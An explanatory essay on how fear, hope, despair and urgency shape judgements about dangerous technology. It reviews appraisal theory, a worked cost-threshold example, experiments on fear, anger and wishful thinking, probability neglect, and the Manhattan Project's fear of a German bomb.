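# Fear, Hope and Judgement about Dangerous Technology

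## What fear, hope, despair and urgency are, and what counts as good judgement

Research on emotion and risk is about how feelings such as fear and hope change what people believe about a danger and what they do about it. Psychologists have studied this mostly in experiments with small stakes, and philosophers have argued about it since antiquity. It also matters in practice, because the people who build, license or warn about dangerous technology usually have feelings about it.

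A biologist wants to know how a virus might become more contagious, and can find out only by making a more contagious strain. A minister has to decide whether to license the work, which might help stop a pandemic but might also start one by accident. Would the biologist and the minister decide better if they were afraid or if they were hopeful? Some people think fear helps us concentrate, while others think it stops us thinking clearly, and people disagree about hope too. They disagree partly because they are vague about what these feelings are and what counts as deciding well.

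### The four states

Psychologists often distinguish emotions by their appraisals. An appraisal is the judgement about a situation that goes with a feeling, such as that the outcome is uncertain or out of one's control. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* gives the example of a woman walking alone at night. She sees a suspicious figure in a dark alley and judges it to be a threat, and her heart speeds up. If she had taken the figure for a neighbour, she would have had no reason to be afraid.

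The psychologist Klaus Scherer listed the appraisals that typically go with fourteen emotions. Penn State's *Summary of Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, a chapter of an online textbook, reproduces the list. These are the entries for fear, despair and worry that matter most for decisions about danger:

| Appraisal | Fear | Despair | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely the outcome seems | High | Very high | Medium |
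| How urgent a response seems | Very high | High | Medium |
| Power to change the outcome | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Ability to adjust to the outcome | Low | Very low | Medium |

Fear, on this account, is what people feel when harm looks likely, they must respond at once and they have very little power over what happens. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes fear a little differently, by low certainty and low control. It contrasts fear with anger, which is just as unpleasant but comes with a sense that events are predictable and that somebody in particular is responsible. Low certainty is compatible with Scherer's "high" likelihood, because certainty here means how predictable and comprehensible the future seems. A person can think a laboratory leak quite likely while having no idea when it would come or how far it would spread.

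Despair is the state of having given up on a wanted outcome because it seems out of reach. Scherer describes a more acute form, sudden and highly urgent, which suits someone who has just had terrible news. A researcher who has concluded over two years that nobody will fix the problem may be closer to what he calls sadness, in which the bad outcome seems just as likely and one's power just as small, but nothing is urgent.

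Fear, hope and despair are emotions, but urgency is an appraisal: the sense, right or wrong, that a decision cannot wait. In Scherer's model, as Penn State's *Implications Check* describes it, people judge how urgent a matter is separately from how probable the outcome is. A dam may be certain to silt up within a century, which leaves plenty of time to act, while an offer that closes at midnight is urgent even if it is probably worthless. A minister can therefore rush a decision over a danger that is not especially likely.

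Scherer's list has no entry for hope. *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* groups it with fear as an emotion of uncertainty, unlike anger and happiness, which go with feeling certain. Seneca compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him, and advised avoiding both emotions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017). When Mackay, Klas and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, asked 299 people what made them fearful and what made them hopeful, 288 expressed fear and 266 expressed hope, so the great majority must have expressed both. Asking about both emotions made that result more likely, and most of the sample called themselves environmentalists. Still, the answers make it hard to treat fear and hope as opposite ends of one scale, and the minister may well feel both at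 once.

Defining emotions by appraisals works better for typical cases than for individual ones. *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), a meta-analysis of 309 studies, found that three quarters of the links psychologists had predicted between specific appraisals and emotions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. At that correlation, an appraisal accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in an emotion.

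*Emotional reactions to climate change*, a survey in France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, notes that emotions arise from judgements and then shift later judgements to match. *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* links the probabilities people state to how much in control an emotion makes them feel. A minister who is afraid because the virus seems dangerous may then judge it more dangerous because she is afraid, and so count the same evidence twice.

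### Hope and optimism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes hope from optimism by how likely a person must think the outcome is, though people often use the two words interchangeably. On philosophers' standard account, to hope for an outcome is to want it and think it possible. Many would add that the person must also dwell on it with some feeling, since people want plenty of possible things without hoping for them. To be optimistic is to want the outcome and think it more likely than not, or at least more likely than the evidence leads other people to think.

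An engineer who gives a safety device a 10% chance of working can hope that it works without being optimistic about it. If it fails, her hope was not a mistake, because she never predicted success. A colleague who put the chance at 70%, and whose favourite devices kept failing, would need to explain why his estimates were so high. *Hope and Optimism* (Milona 2020) distinguishes a general expectation that things will go well from optimism about a particular goal. The engineer may be optimistic in general but pessimistic about this device.

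*Differentiating hope from optimism by examining self-reported appraisals and linguistic content* reports an experiment in which people wrote about future events that made them feel either hope or optimism. The researchers expected hope to involve more uncertainty, effort and even fear than optimism. The events that made people hopeful did seem more uncertain and less pleasant to them than the events that made people optimistic.

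Psychologists who study climate change tend to define hope in terms of action. For Mackay and colleagues, hope is the belief that good outcomes may come about if people act against the threat. This definition excludes a patient's hope for a miraculous cure, but it suits technology fairly well, because the outcome there depends a great deal on what people do. In the four-country survey, people who believed that everyone together could deal with the problem were more hopeful about it. This belief is a form of efficacy, which is confidence that an available action would work and that a person or their group can carry it out. The survey found only a correlation, so it can't show whether the confidence or the hope came first.

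Unlike making researchers more optimistic, making them more hopeful doesn't require changing their forecasts. Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to hope despite very poor odds.

### Feelings about the matter and feelings from elsewhere

When the biologist is deciding whether to study the virus, her fear of the virus is an integral emotion, because it comes from the thing she is deciding about. If a lorry nearly hit her on the way to work and she is still shaken when she fills in the risk assessment, that fear is incidental. It has carried over from something unrelated to the decision.

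Incidental fear contains no information about viruses, so it is hard to defend as a guide. Lerner and colleagues report that it typically carries over into people's judgements without their being aware of it. They cite economists who found a link between sunshine and stock market performance across 26 countries, perhaps because investors mistake a good mood for good prospects.

There is a better case for trusting integral fear, which is fear about the thing being decided. The same review describes patients with damage to a region of the frontal lobe that links emotion to reasoning. They understood that one gamble was worse than another and still kept choosing it, even to the point of bankruptcy, apparently because they lacked the twinge of fear that deters other people. But integral fear can also mislead. The review gives the example of a traveller who is afraid to fly and drives instead,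 although driving the same distance is much more likely to kill him.

Researchers have seldom studied the two kinds of feeling together, as Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) point out. There is therefore little evidence about people who have both at once, like the biologist who is afraid of the virus and shaken by the lorry on the same morning.

### What deciding well means

In *Emotion and Rationality*, Pham separately reviewed how emotion affects self-control, risk-taking and the accuracy of beliefs, and found that the effects differed. Intense bad feeling, for example, disrupted people's self-control without necessarily making them take more risks. He concluded that any blanket verdict on whether emotion is rational would be misleading.

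Judgement about dangerous technology can be divided in a similar way. Beliefs should be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of many possible accidents a 2% chance, about 2 in 100 should occur. Choices should reflect how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and what people would have to give up to prevent it. People also have to follow through on their choices. A minister may rightly decide on regular laboratory inspections but then let them lapse when the budget tightens.

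The stakes have to include what is at stake for other people. Pham gives the example of a bystander who takes on an armed mugger to rescue the victim. This goes against the bystander's own interest, but hardly anyone would call it irrational.

A person can meet one of these standards and fail another. A calm expert may forecast a danger very well and do nothing about it. Another expert, who is frightened and overestimates the danger, may still install the right safeguard and maintain it for years.

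Persuading others is separate from these other achievements and isn't evidence of them. If a frightening speech wins a vote to ban the biologist's research, the vote shows that the speech moved its audience, but it might have moved them just as much if the danger had been a tenth of the size. Mackay and colleagues collected their lists of fears and hopes partly to help campaigners choose material that their audience would find relevant. That is sensible advice about persuasion, but it doesn't establish whether the fears are accurate. Failure to persuade doesn't count against a warning either, since people have ignored good ones.

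### A worked example

Suppose a precaution costs 2 units and fully prevents a loss of 100. Without it, the expected loss is 100 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of the accident. The precaution is worth taking when 100 × *p* is more than 2, that is, when *p* is above 2%. (This treats a 2% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 2. Someone especially anxious to avoid the worst would set the bar lower.)

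A calm minister puts the probability at 1% and declines. The same minister, frightened, puts it at 5% and pays.

If the true figure is 3%, fear has corrected her choice. She would have lost 3 units on average by declining the precaution and loses 2 by taking it, so she is 1 unit better off. If the true figure is 0.5%, fear has made her choice worse, because she loses 2 units to avoid an average loss of half a unit. Whether the same fear helps depends on which way her calm estimate was already wrong. It was too low in the first case and, if anything, too high in the second. Even the fright from the lorry could have led her to the better choice by luck.

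Fear can also lead to a better choice without making the estimate more accurate. If the true figure is 3%, the calm and frightened estimates are both two percentage points off. If it is 2.1%, the frightened estimate is further off, whether the error is measured in points or as a ratio, but it still leads to the right choice. Fear changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. If the loss were 10,000 units, the threshold would be 0.02%, and the minister would pay whether calm or frightened.

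Despair can change a different estimate, the chance that the precaution works. Say the minister accepts the 5% but has come to believe that the precaution would work only one time in ten. She now thinks it prevents an expected loss of 10 × *p*, which exceeds its cost only when *p* is above 20%, so she does nothing, even though her estimate of the danger may be perfect. Hope without optimism changes neither estimate. If it makes a difference, it is more likely to affect whether she keeps the precaution going.

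Urgency can make a minister decide before she has found out more. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 3% or 0.5%, and a study costing 0.1 units would show which. Without the study, she has to use the average, 1.75%, and so declines the precaution, at an expected cost of 1.75 units. With the study, she buys the precaution only if the probability is 3%, and her expected cost, including the study, falls to 1.35 units. If she skips the study because she wrongly feels that there is no time, her expected cost is therefore 0.4 units higher than it needed to be. She avoids this loss by doing the study only if there is time for it.

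### Why existential risks are hard to score

The example works because we are given the true figure, but nobody has one for the largest dangers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Extinction of the human species* explains that this includes a collapse that humanity survives but never recovers from.

Testing anyone's calibration takes many outcomes, even for ordinary accidents. An accident with a 5% chance each year has more than a one-in-three chance of not happening for twenty years, and one with a 1% chance has about a four-in-five chance, so two quiet decades do little to show whether the calm minister or the frightened one was right. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way at all. *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, observes that nobody can live through an extinction and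 learn from the mistake. It also warns of observation selection effects. Anyone who looks back over history will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the odds were good or terrible, so our survival is weak evidence that they were good.

Researchers can therefore test calibration only on lesser events, such as laboratory leaks or reactor accidents, and a forecaster who predicts leaks well might still predict extinction badly. Feelings have the same problem, because the gamblers without brain damage learned to fear the bad gamble by losing money on it, and no one has had comparable experience of extinction.

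## Experiments on how fear, anger and hope change risk estimates

Experiments since about 2000 suggest that fear and anger tend to move people's estimates of risk in opposite directions. Early research on emotion and judgement mostly sorted feelings into pleasant and unpleasant ones, which implied that a minister in a bad mood would expect the worst whether she was frightened or angry.

### Why anger can make people optimistic

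In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) tested the theory that people who feel an emotion keep applying its typical appraisals to whatever they think about next, until the problem that caused the emotion is over. They call this the appraisal-tendency framework. Anger goes with a sense of certainty and control, so someone who is angry with a colleague and then thinks about a virus will tend to see the virus as predictable and controllable, and so less risky. A frightened person carries over uncertainty and a lack of control, which makes the same virus seem riskier.

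They ran four studies, three of which Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) later repeated in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. In these three, participants reported how fearful or angry they generally were. In one, people imagined an epidemic and chose between saving a known number of lives and taking a gamble that might save everybody or nobody. Fearful people tended to prefer the known result, while angry people were readier to gamble. In another, people estimated their chances of experiencing various good and bad events compared with other people's. Fearful people were pessimistic and angry people were optimistic. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's, which is hard to explain if all that matters is whether a feeling is pleasant.

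Fearful and angry people's risk estimates differed much more for ambiguous events, where it is unclear how predictable or controllable the outcome is, than for unambiguous ones. This makes sense if people judge ambiguous events using whatever appraisal they already have in mind. Accidents with a new technology are usually ambiguous. In the fourth study, Lerner and Keltner made people angry or afraid instead of asking about their usual temperament, and found the same pattern.

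Some of the original results were statistically weak. Lu and colleagues point out that a few had p-values of 0.055 or 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. These counted as support only because Lerner and Keltner used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction.

### The experiment after 11 September

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were able to test the theory on a danger that people across the United States really feared. That November they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, and published the main results in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003).

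*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each participant to a fear, anger or sadness group. The fear group wrote about what frightened them most about the September 11 attacks, in enough detail that a reader might feel afraid too. They then saw a picture and heard a recording that warned of anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what made them angry and saw people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks. The sadness group saw a pregnant widow mourning her husband.

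Everyone then estimated the probability of eight events in the next 12 months, first for themselves and then for the average American. Five of the events involved terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack or taking antibiotics against anthrax. The other three were routine, such as catching the flu.

Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The pattern was the same for fear and anger that people felt before the experiment. According to *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (Carpenter, 2003), a news report on the study, frightened people were even more pessimistic about dying from causes unrelated to terrorism.

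One worry about this design is that a warning about anthrax also gives people a reason to expect more attacks, whatever they feel about it. But the warning gave them no reason to expect more deaths from illness or ordinary crime, and it can't explain the pattern in the emotions people had beforehand. The survey also had no neutral-mood group, so the researchers could compare frightened people with angry ones but couldn't tell how far either group had moved from a calm estimate.

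Anger and fear were also linked to support for different policies, even after the researchers allowed for people's politics. Angry people were more in favour of deporting foreigners without valid visas. Frightened people thought the country was in more danger, yet they preferred conciliatory policies such as better relations with the Muslim world. Frightening the public about a threat therefore doesn't always make it want tougher measures.

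Men gave lower risk estimates than women, but 60 to 80% of this gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how afraid and angry people were. This figure is less certain than the experiment's effects, because researchers cannot randomly assign gender. In another analysis of the same survey, Fischhoff and colleagues found that gender did not predict the emotions people reported, so the share may depend on the measure of emotion.

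Factors other than emotion also influenced the estimates. People who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center put their chance of injury in a terrorist attack at 31% on average, compared with 20% for people further away, yet the two groups reported similar emotions. The closer group may have reasoned that terrorists would return to the same targets.

### Comparing the estimates with what happened

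*More Afraid Than We Should Be* (Vedantam 2003, *Washington Post*) reported that participants put their own chance of being a direct victim of terrorism in the next year at 20% on average, and the average American's at 48%. The United States had about 285 million people, so a 20% risk would have meant about 57 million victims in a year, or more than 150,000 a day, compared with almost 3,000 people killed in the attacks of 11 September.

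No major terrorist attacks occurred in the United States in the following year. The frightened group and the angry group had both given estimates that were far too high, but the angry group's were closer. Anger seems to lower estimates of danger generally, and people here had started out much too high, so the angry group's smaller error doesn't mean that anger made them better judges of terrorism.

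The averages also make the public look more alarmed than it was. Among people who lived more than 100 miles from the World Trade Center, the average estimate of their own chance of injury was about 20%, but the median was only 10%, which is still far too high. About a fifth of the group answered exactly 50%, and those answers contribute about 10 of the 20 percentage points in the average. Fischhoff and colleagues suggest that many of these people meant "I don't know" or didn't want to think about it.

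Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism*, argue that people's estimates should have risen after the attacks, because the earlier probability of a major attack was low and very uncertain. When people know little about a risk, they can learn a lot from one event. Fischhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low estimates turned out to be more accurate, but add that nobody can say who had reasoned better without a formal analysis of the evidence available in November 2001.

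*Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) reports a follow-up survey of many of the same people at the end of 2002. A Carnegie Mellon press release, *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005), summarises the results. People thought attacks less likely than they had a year earlier, but fear still made them more pessimistic than anger did. When asked to recall their 2001 estimates, they remembered being more optimistic than they had been. The anger group remembered more optimism than the fear group did.

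This makes it harder for people to learn from a false alarm. If the minister estimated 5% when she was frightened but remembers it as a sensible 2%, she has no reason to distrust the next estimate she makes when frightened. Fischhoff advised checking past decisions against historical records instead of relying on memory.

### How well the finding has held up

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples totalling 9,544 people. Some studies made people afraid, and others measured how anxious people generally were. In both cases the fear was incidental, meaning that it was unrelated to the risky decision. More fearful people took fewer risks or judged risks to be greater, with an average correlation of 0.22.

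A correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution is small to moderate. If both traits followed a bell curve in a large group of people, about 57% of the more fearful half would also be in the more cautious half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. A minister who knew only that an adviser was frightened could infer very little about how cautious that adviser was likely to be.

The results also varied widely, with correlations from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies frightened people took significantly more risks. Effects were larger on average in studies of clinically anxious people and in decisions with real rewards, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Across the 53 results where Wake and colleagues could check, studies that produced bigger differences in fear did not produce significantly bigger differences in risk-taking.

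The average correlation was 0.13 in experiments that compared fear with anger and 0.25 in those that compared fear with a neutral state. The appraisal-tendency framework predicts the opposite, because if fear makes people cautious and anger makes them bold, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral mood. This is weak evidence against the framework, since only 15 results came from comparisons with anger and the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant.

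Lu and colleagues ran the most direct check, a replication that surveyed 780 Americans online. Reviewers approved their plan before they collected any data, so they could not choose analyses to suit the results. They also measured fear and anger on continuous scales, whereas in one of the original studies Lerner and Keltner had compared only people who scored high on one emotion and lower on the others.

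| What the framework predicts | Result in the replication |
|---|---|
| Fear goes with pessimism and anger with optimism about future events in general | Supported |
| The same pattern for positive events | Supported |
| The same pattern for ambiguous events | Supported |
| The same pattern for negative events | Not supported |
| Fear goes with avoiding gambles and anger with taking them | Not supported |
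| Hope acts like fear when events are ambiguous | Not supported |

The failure for negative events matters most here because accidents and attacks are negative events. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the study in which Lerner and Keltner made people angry or afraid, so their results concern people's usual temperament and do not show what happens when something suddenly frightens a person. The 2001 national experiment is better evidence about that, although it is a single experiment from an unusual month.

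Hope was a good test of the framework because, like fear, it goes with uncertainty and a lack of control, but it is pleasant. If these appraisals drive the effect, hopeful people should be pessimistic about ambiguous events, as fearful people are. The opposite is also plausible, because hopeful people may pay more attention to what could go right and feel more able to deal with problems. The results did not support the framework's prediction.

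That does not prove that hope has no effect on estimates. In the review published with Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Maximilian Primbs recommended equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Still, the sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.12 with 95% probability, so a strong effect in the predicted direction would probably have shown up. At present there are no good grounds for concluding that an engineer's hope is distorting her forecast.

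### When people don't want to see the danger

The evidence so far concerns people's estimates of distant events. People who run a reactor or a laboratory also have to interpret evidence as it arrives, such as a blurred scan or an odd instrument reading, and they may badly want it to mean that nothing is wrong. Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true.

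Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether anxiety causes wishful thinking in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. They ran five experiments with 1,714 people in total. In the first, 60 people in a laboratory in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If it appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock in the next few seconds. The other tilt was safe. The researchers set the strength of the shock separately for each person, at a level that person rated 7 to 9 on a ten-point pain scale.

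Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and the researchers paid people for correct answers, so it made sense to report the tilt as accurately as possible. But participants who could believe they had seen the safe pattern would have a more comfortable wait. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so a preference for saying "left" could not have produced the result.

People identified the safe pattern correctly 72.3% of the time and the dangerous one 68.6% of the time. The researchers then replaced the shocks with losses of money and tried other visual tasks.

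| Task | What people feared | Gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one striped patch | Electric shock | 4 percentage points |
| Tilt of one striped patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 17 points |
| Overall tilt of eight patches in a row | Losing £1 | 4 points |
| Whether more dots were red or blue | Losing £1 | 8 points |

Averaged over all participants in these four experiments, accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones, so people missed real warnings more often than they raised false alarms. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the same kind of payments as either losses or gains. The bias towards good news appeared only with losses, and with gains people were if anything pessimistic. This suggests that dread contributes more to wishful thinking than desire does, which may explain why earlier experiments, which mostly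 offered prizes, had found so little of it.

The researchers also wrote down a simple model of someone who weighs the comfort of a false belief against its cost. The model predicts the amount of wishful thinking, *W*, as

*W* = 2*σqZ* / (*M* + 2*λ*)

Here *σ* is how much the person suffers from dread, *q* is the chance of a shock if the dangerous pattern appears, *Z* is how bad the shock is, *M* is the reward for accuracy and *λ* is how hard it is to deceive oneself. It is harder to deceive oneself about a clear picture than a blurred one, so *λ* rises as the evidence gets clearer.

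If the model is right, people should show more wishful thinking when the evidence is unclear, and they did in all of the first four experiments. They should also show less when accuracy pays better and more when the loss is larger, but neither happened as predicted. In the experiment with one striped patch and monetary losses, the gap in accuracy was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10p and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people report more anxiety but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

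Rewards did help in the dot task, where people could take their time and count. People who worked harder for a bigger reward became more accurate and less wishful. A reward can get people to look more carefully, and what they see then makes a comforting belief harder to hold, but they do not seem to give up the belief just because it loses them a reward. This suggests that a laboratory worried about its staff's optimism should provide better instruments and more time rather than pay bonuses for being right.

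Most participants leaned towards the safe answer, but some leaned the other way. People who showed wishful thinking in one half of the trials tended to show it in the other half, and people who reported more anxiety tended to show more of it.

### When threat makes people listen to bad news

Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, found what looks like the opposite. They told 19 people that they would end the session by giving a speech on a surprise topic while a panel judged them live. These participants could see the room with the panel's chairs set out, and had 30 seconds to attempt six hard maths problems. A control group of 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got easy problems.

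Everyone then estimated their own chances of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary and card fraud. After each estimate, they saw how often the event happens to people like them, and later they made the estimates again. For someone who put her chance of burglary at 20%, an average of 30% was bad news and an average of 10% was good news. The researchers measured how closely the size of people's revisions matched the size of their original errors.

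In the control group, the match was closer for good news than for bad. People expecting to give a speech showed no such bias, because they took more account of bad news than the control group did and about as much of good news. Those whose anxiety and sweating rose most took in bad news best. A similar link between anxiety and taking in bad news appeared in 28 Colorado firefighters, who were tested on duty between calls.

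The groups were small, and other researchers doubt that the underlying bias exists. The number people see is an average, and someone who has good reasons to think she differs from it might revise her estimates by different amounts after good and bad news without being biased. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* answers this objection with a simulation, which found that a reasoner who followed the rules of probability would not have shown the bias that participants did. Garrett and colleagues have a further defence because they assigned people to the two groups at random. A flaw in the measure could explain the difference between the groups only if it affected one group more than the other. This is possible, since the groups' first estimates differed in some respects, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for those differences.

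*Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* used the same task and found a possible link with behaviour. Participants judged how likely consequences of climate change were and then saw scientific projections. Those who were slower to accept bad news than good news later did less for the environment. The study didn't make anyone anxious, so it can't show whether fear would have helped.

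### What might reconcile the two results

Engelmann and colleagues found that anxious people overlooked danger, while Garrett and colleagues found that anxious people paid more attention to it. One likely reason is that the anxiety had different sources. In the shock experiment, people feared the shock that the picture might signal, so misreading the picture could comfort them. Someone dreading a speech gets no comfort from believing that burglary is rare. If this is right, the biologist's fear of her virus might lead her to misread a worrying result, while her fright from the lorry might make her take the result more seriously. This would weaken the usual case for trusting integral fear over incidental fear.

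It can't be the whole explanation, though. In the 2001 survey, fear of terrorism raised people's estimates of its risk, although they would surely have liked to believe they were safe. The clarity of the evidence may matter too. Garrett and colleagues gave people a plain percentage, which is hard to misread, and Engelmann and colleagues found the least wishful thinking when the pictures were easy to make out.

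Whether people can protect themselves may also matter. No answer could prevent the shock, whereas a person who learns that burglary is common can buy a better lock. Anxiety might make people look for danger when they can protect themselves and look away when they can't. If so, a laboratory's staff would probably be more honest about warning signs if they had the authority to stop an experiment. None of these researchers varied all three conditions in one study, so this remains a plausible guess.

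### When probability stops mattering

Even a minister with an accurate estimate may not use it. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. The standard demonstration comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine a risk of either losing $20 or getting a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some people imagined a 1% risk and others a 99% risk, and they said how much they would pay to avoid it. These were the median answers:

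| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid much more to avoid losing money when the risk was much higher, but making the risk of a shock 99 times as large raised what they paid to avoid it by less than half. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so people were paying about 70 times too much. They also overpaid to avoid the small chance of losing money, but they paid only five to six times too much.

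Rottenstreich and Hsee attribute this neglect of probability to emotion. They argue that people picture the shock, and the picture is just as unpleasant whether the chance is 1% or 99%. But a shock, unlike $20, has no obvious price. It is easy to calculate that 1% of $20 is 20 cents but hard to put 1% of a shock into dollars, so some of the neglect may come from the difficulty of the calculation. The payments were also hypothetical.

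In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the experiment to explain how democracies regulate risk. He argued that when a danger is vivid, people demand protection from the worst case and hardly ask how likely it is, and governments that respond to them spend heavily on remote dangers. He thought officials should usually try to inform the public rather than simply give in to its fears. But he accepted that fear is itself a harm, because it makes people miserable and leads them to avoid ordinary activities, so a cheap measure that reassures them can be worthwhile even if it prevents few accidents.

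People's views on anti-terrorism spending fit his account. They prioritize preventing attacks that would be severe and upsetting, mostly regardless of how likely the attacks are. Pointing out the likelihood beforehand changes their priorities, but once they think an attack has happened, reminding them that it was unlikely doesn't change how much they blame officials. A minister who sensibly spends little on a remote danger can therefore expect as much blame if it happens as if it had been likely, which gives her a reason to overspend even if she is calm.

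Probability neglect is a different mistake from overestimating a danger and needs a different remedy. Better evidence can help a minister who overestimates the risk of a leak, but it won't help one who would pay for the precaution at any probability, even one far below the 2% at which it is worth its cost, until she takes the probability into account. Neglect can also lead to too little protection. The people who imagined the shock would pay only $3 more to avoid a 99% risk than a 1% risk, so someone who gets used to ignoring small risks of a shock may also spend too little when the shock is almost certain.

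### Accuracy and stakes

Most of these experiments measure whether an emotion raises or lowers people's risk estimates, but have no correct answer to compare those estimates with. If fear raises a person's estimate of her chance of a heart attack, the result counts as pessimism whether she is a marathon runner or a heavy smoker. The striped patch's tilt did have a correct answer, and anxiety made people worse at recognising danger in that task. The burglary figures are a weaker standard because they are averages, and a particular person's risk may be higher or lower. Garrett and colleagues' participants started with estimates close to those figures on average, so a habit of accepting good news and resisting bad news would gradually have made them too optimistic. The threat of having to give a speech probably helped their accuracy in that setting.

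The stakes were also small. The largest loss in a single trial of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments was £5, and many of the studies that Wake and colleagues combined used imaginary outcomes. In Wake and colleagues' analysis, fear had about twice as large an effect on decisions when the rewards were real. But making the loss fifty times bigger hardly changed people's wishful thinking, and stronger fear did not reliably make people more cautious. So these results can't simply be scaled up to a reactor or a pandemic, and it would be unethical to make people in an experiment believe that one was about to kill them.

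The participants were also mostly members of the public who answered alone, within seconds or minutes, about subjects they had no special training in. A minister deciding how to respond to a virus has weeks, a staff of experts, and colleagues who may be angry when she is afraid. The group's errors might cancel out, or they might all fear the same thing and make the same mistake.

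## How fear of a rival drove the atomic bomb and the missile build-up

The physicists who launched the American atomic bomb project had expert colleagues, months to think and every reason to get the answer right, but they all feared a German bomb that never existed. Some fifteen years later, another group of American experts feared a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist either. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) argues that both groups helped push their country into a crash programme by mistake and left the world in more danger.

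### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. Then scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result in *Nature* in February 1939. According to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, Szilárd and two fellow émigrés, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, feared the discovery could win the coming war for the Nazis. They doubted anyone would listen to them, so they got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939.

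Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. It cost $2 billion and had a peak workforce of about 125,000, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026).

The American scientists' fear peaked as the work moved from research to production. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and might have started sooner. The memo also helped his case for speeding up his own programme, although Wellerstein thinks the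 fear was genuine.

Germany, meanwhile, was scaling back. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the army soon gave up its uranium project. By June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had concluded that trying for a bomb was futile. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never had a bomb programme. The uranium project cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, and nobody in it had worked out how a bomb would function. They think Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs at most, and only if it had started by about mid-1940 and almost everything had gone well.

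Fear usually makes people avoid risks, as the experiments found, but in a race the cautious choice isn't obvious. Szilárd saw leaving the bomb alone as the risky choice. Werner Heisenberg, the key figure in the German project, also grew concerned that the other side would get a bomb first, according to Plokhy in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Yet Germany did not start a crash programme, so fear of a rival can't be enough on its own. The Americans also believed they could build a bomb in time, and they had the money to try.

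### What the Allies knew, and when

*The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Watson, 2018) claims that British intelligence learned of the German decision in June 1942 from Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist spying for Britain in Berlin. Watson says the British kept the news from the Americans, partly because some officials worried that it would weaken the Allies' resolve to build their own bomb. If so, the United States could have known before the Manhattan Project was properly under way. But *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* (Lustig) calls the evidence for Rosbaud's report thin. It comes mainly from a single 1986 book, and the British secret service would not even confirm that it had a file on him.

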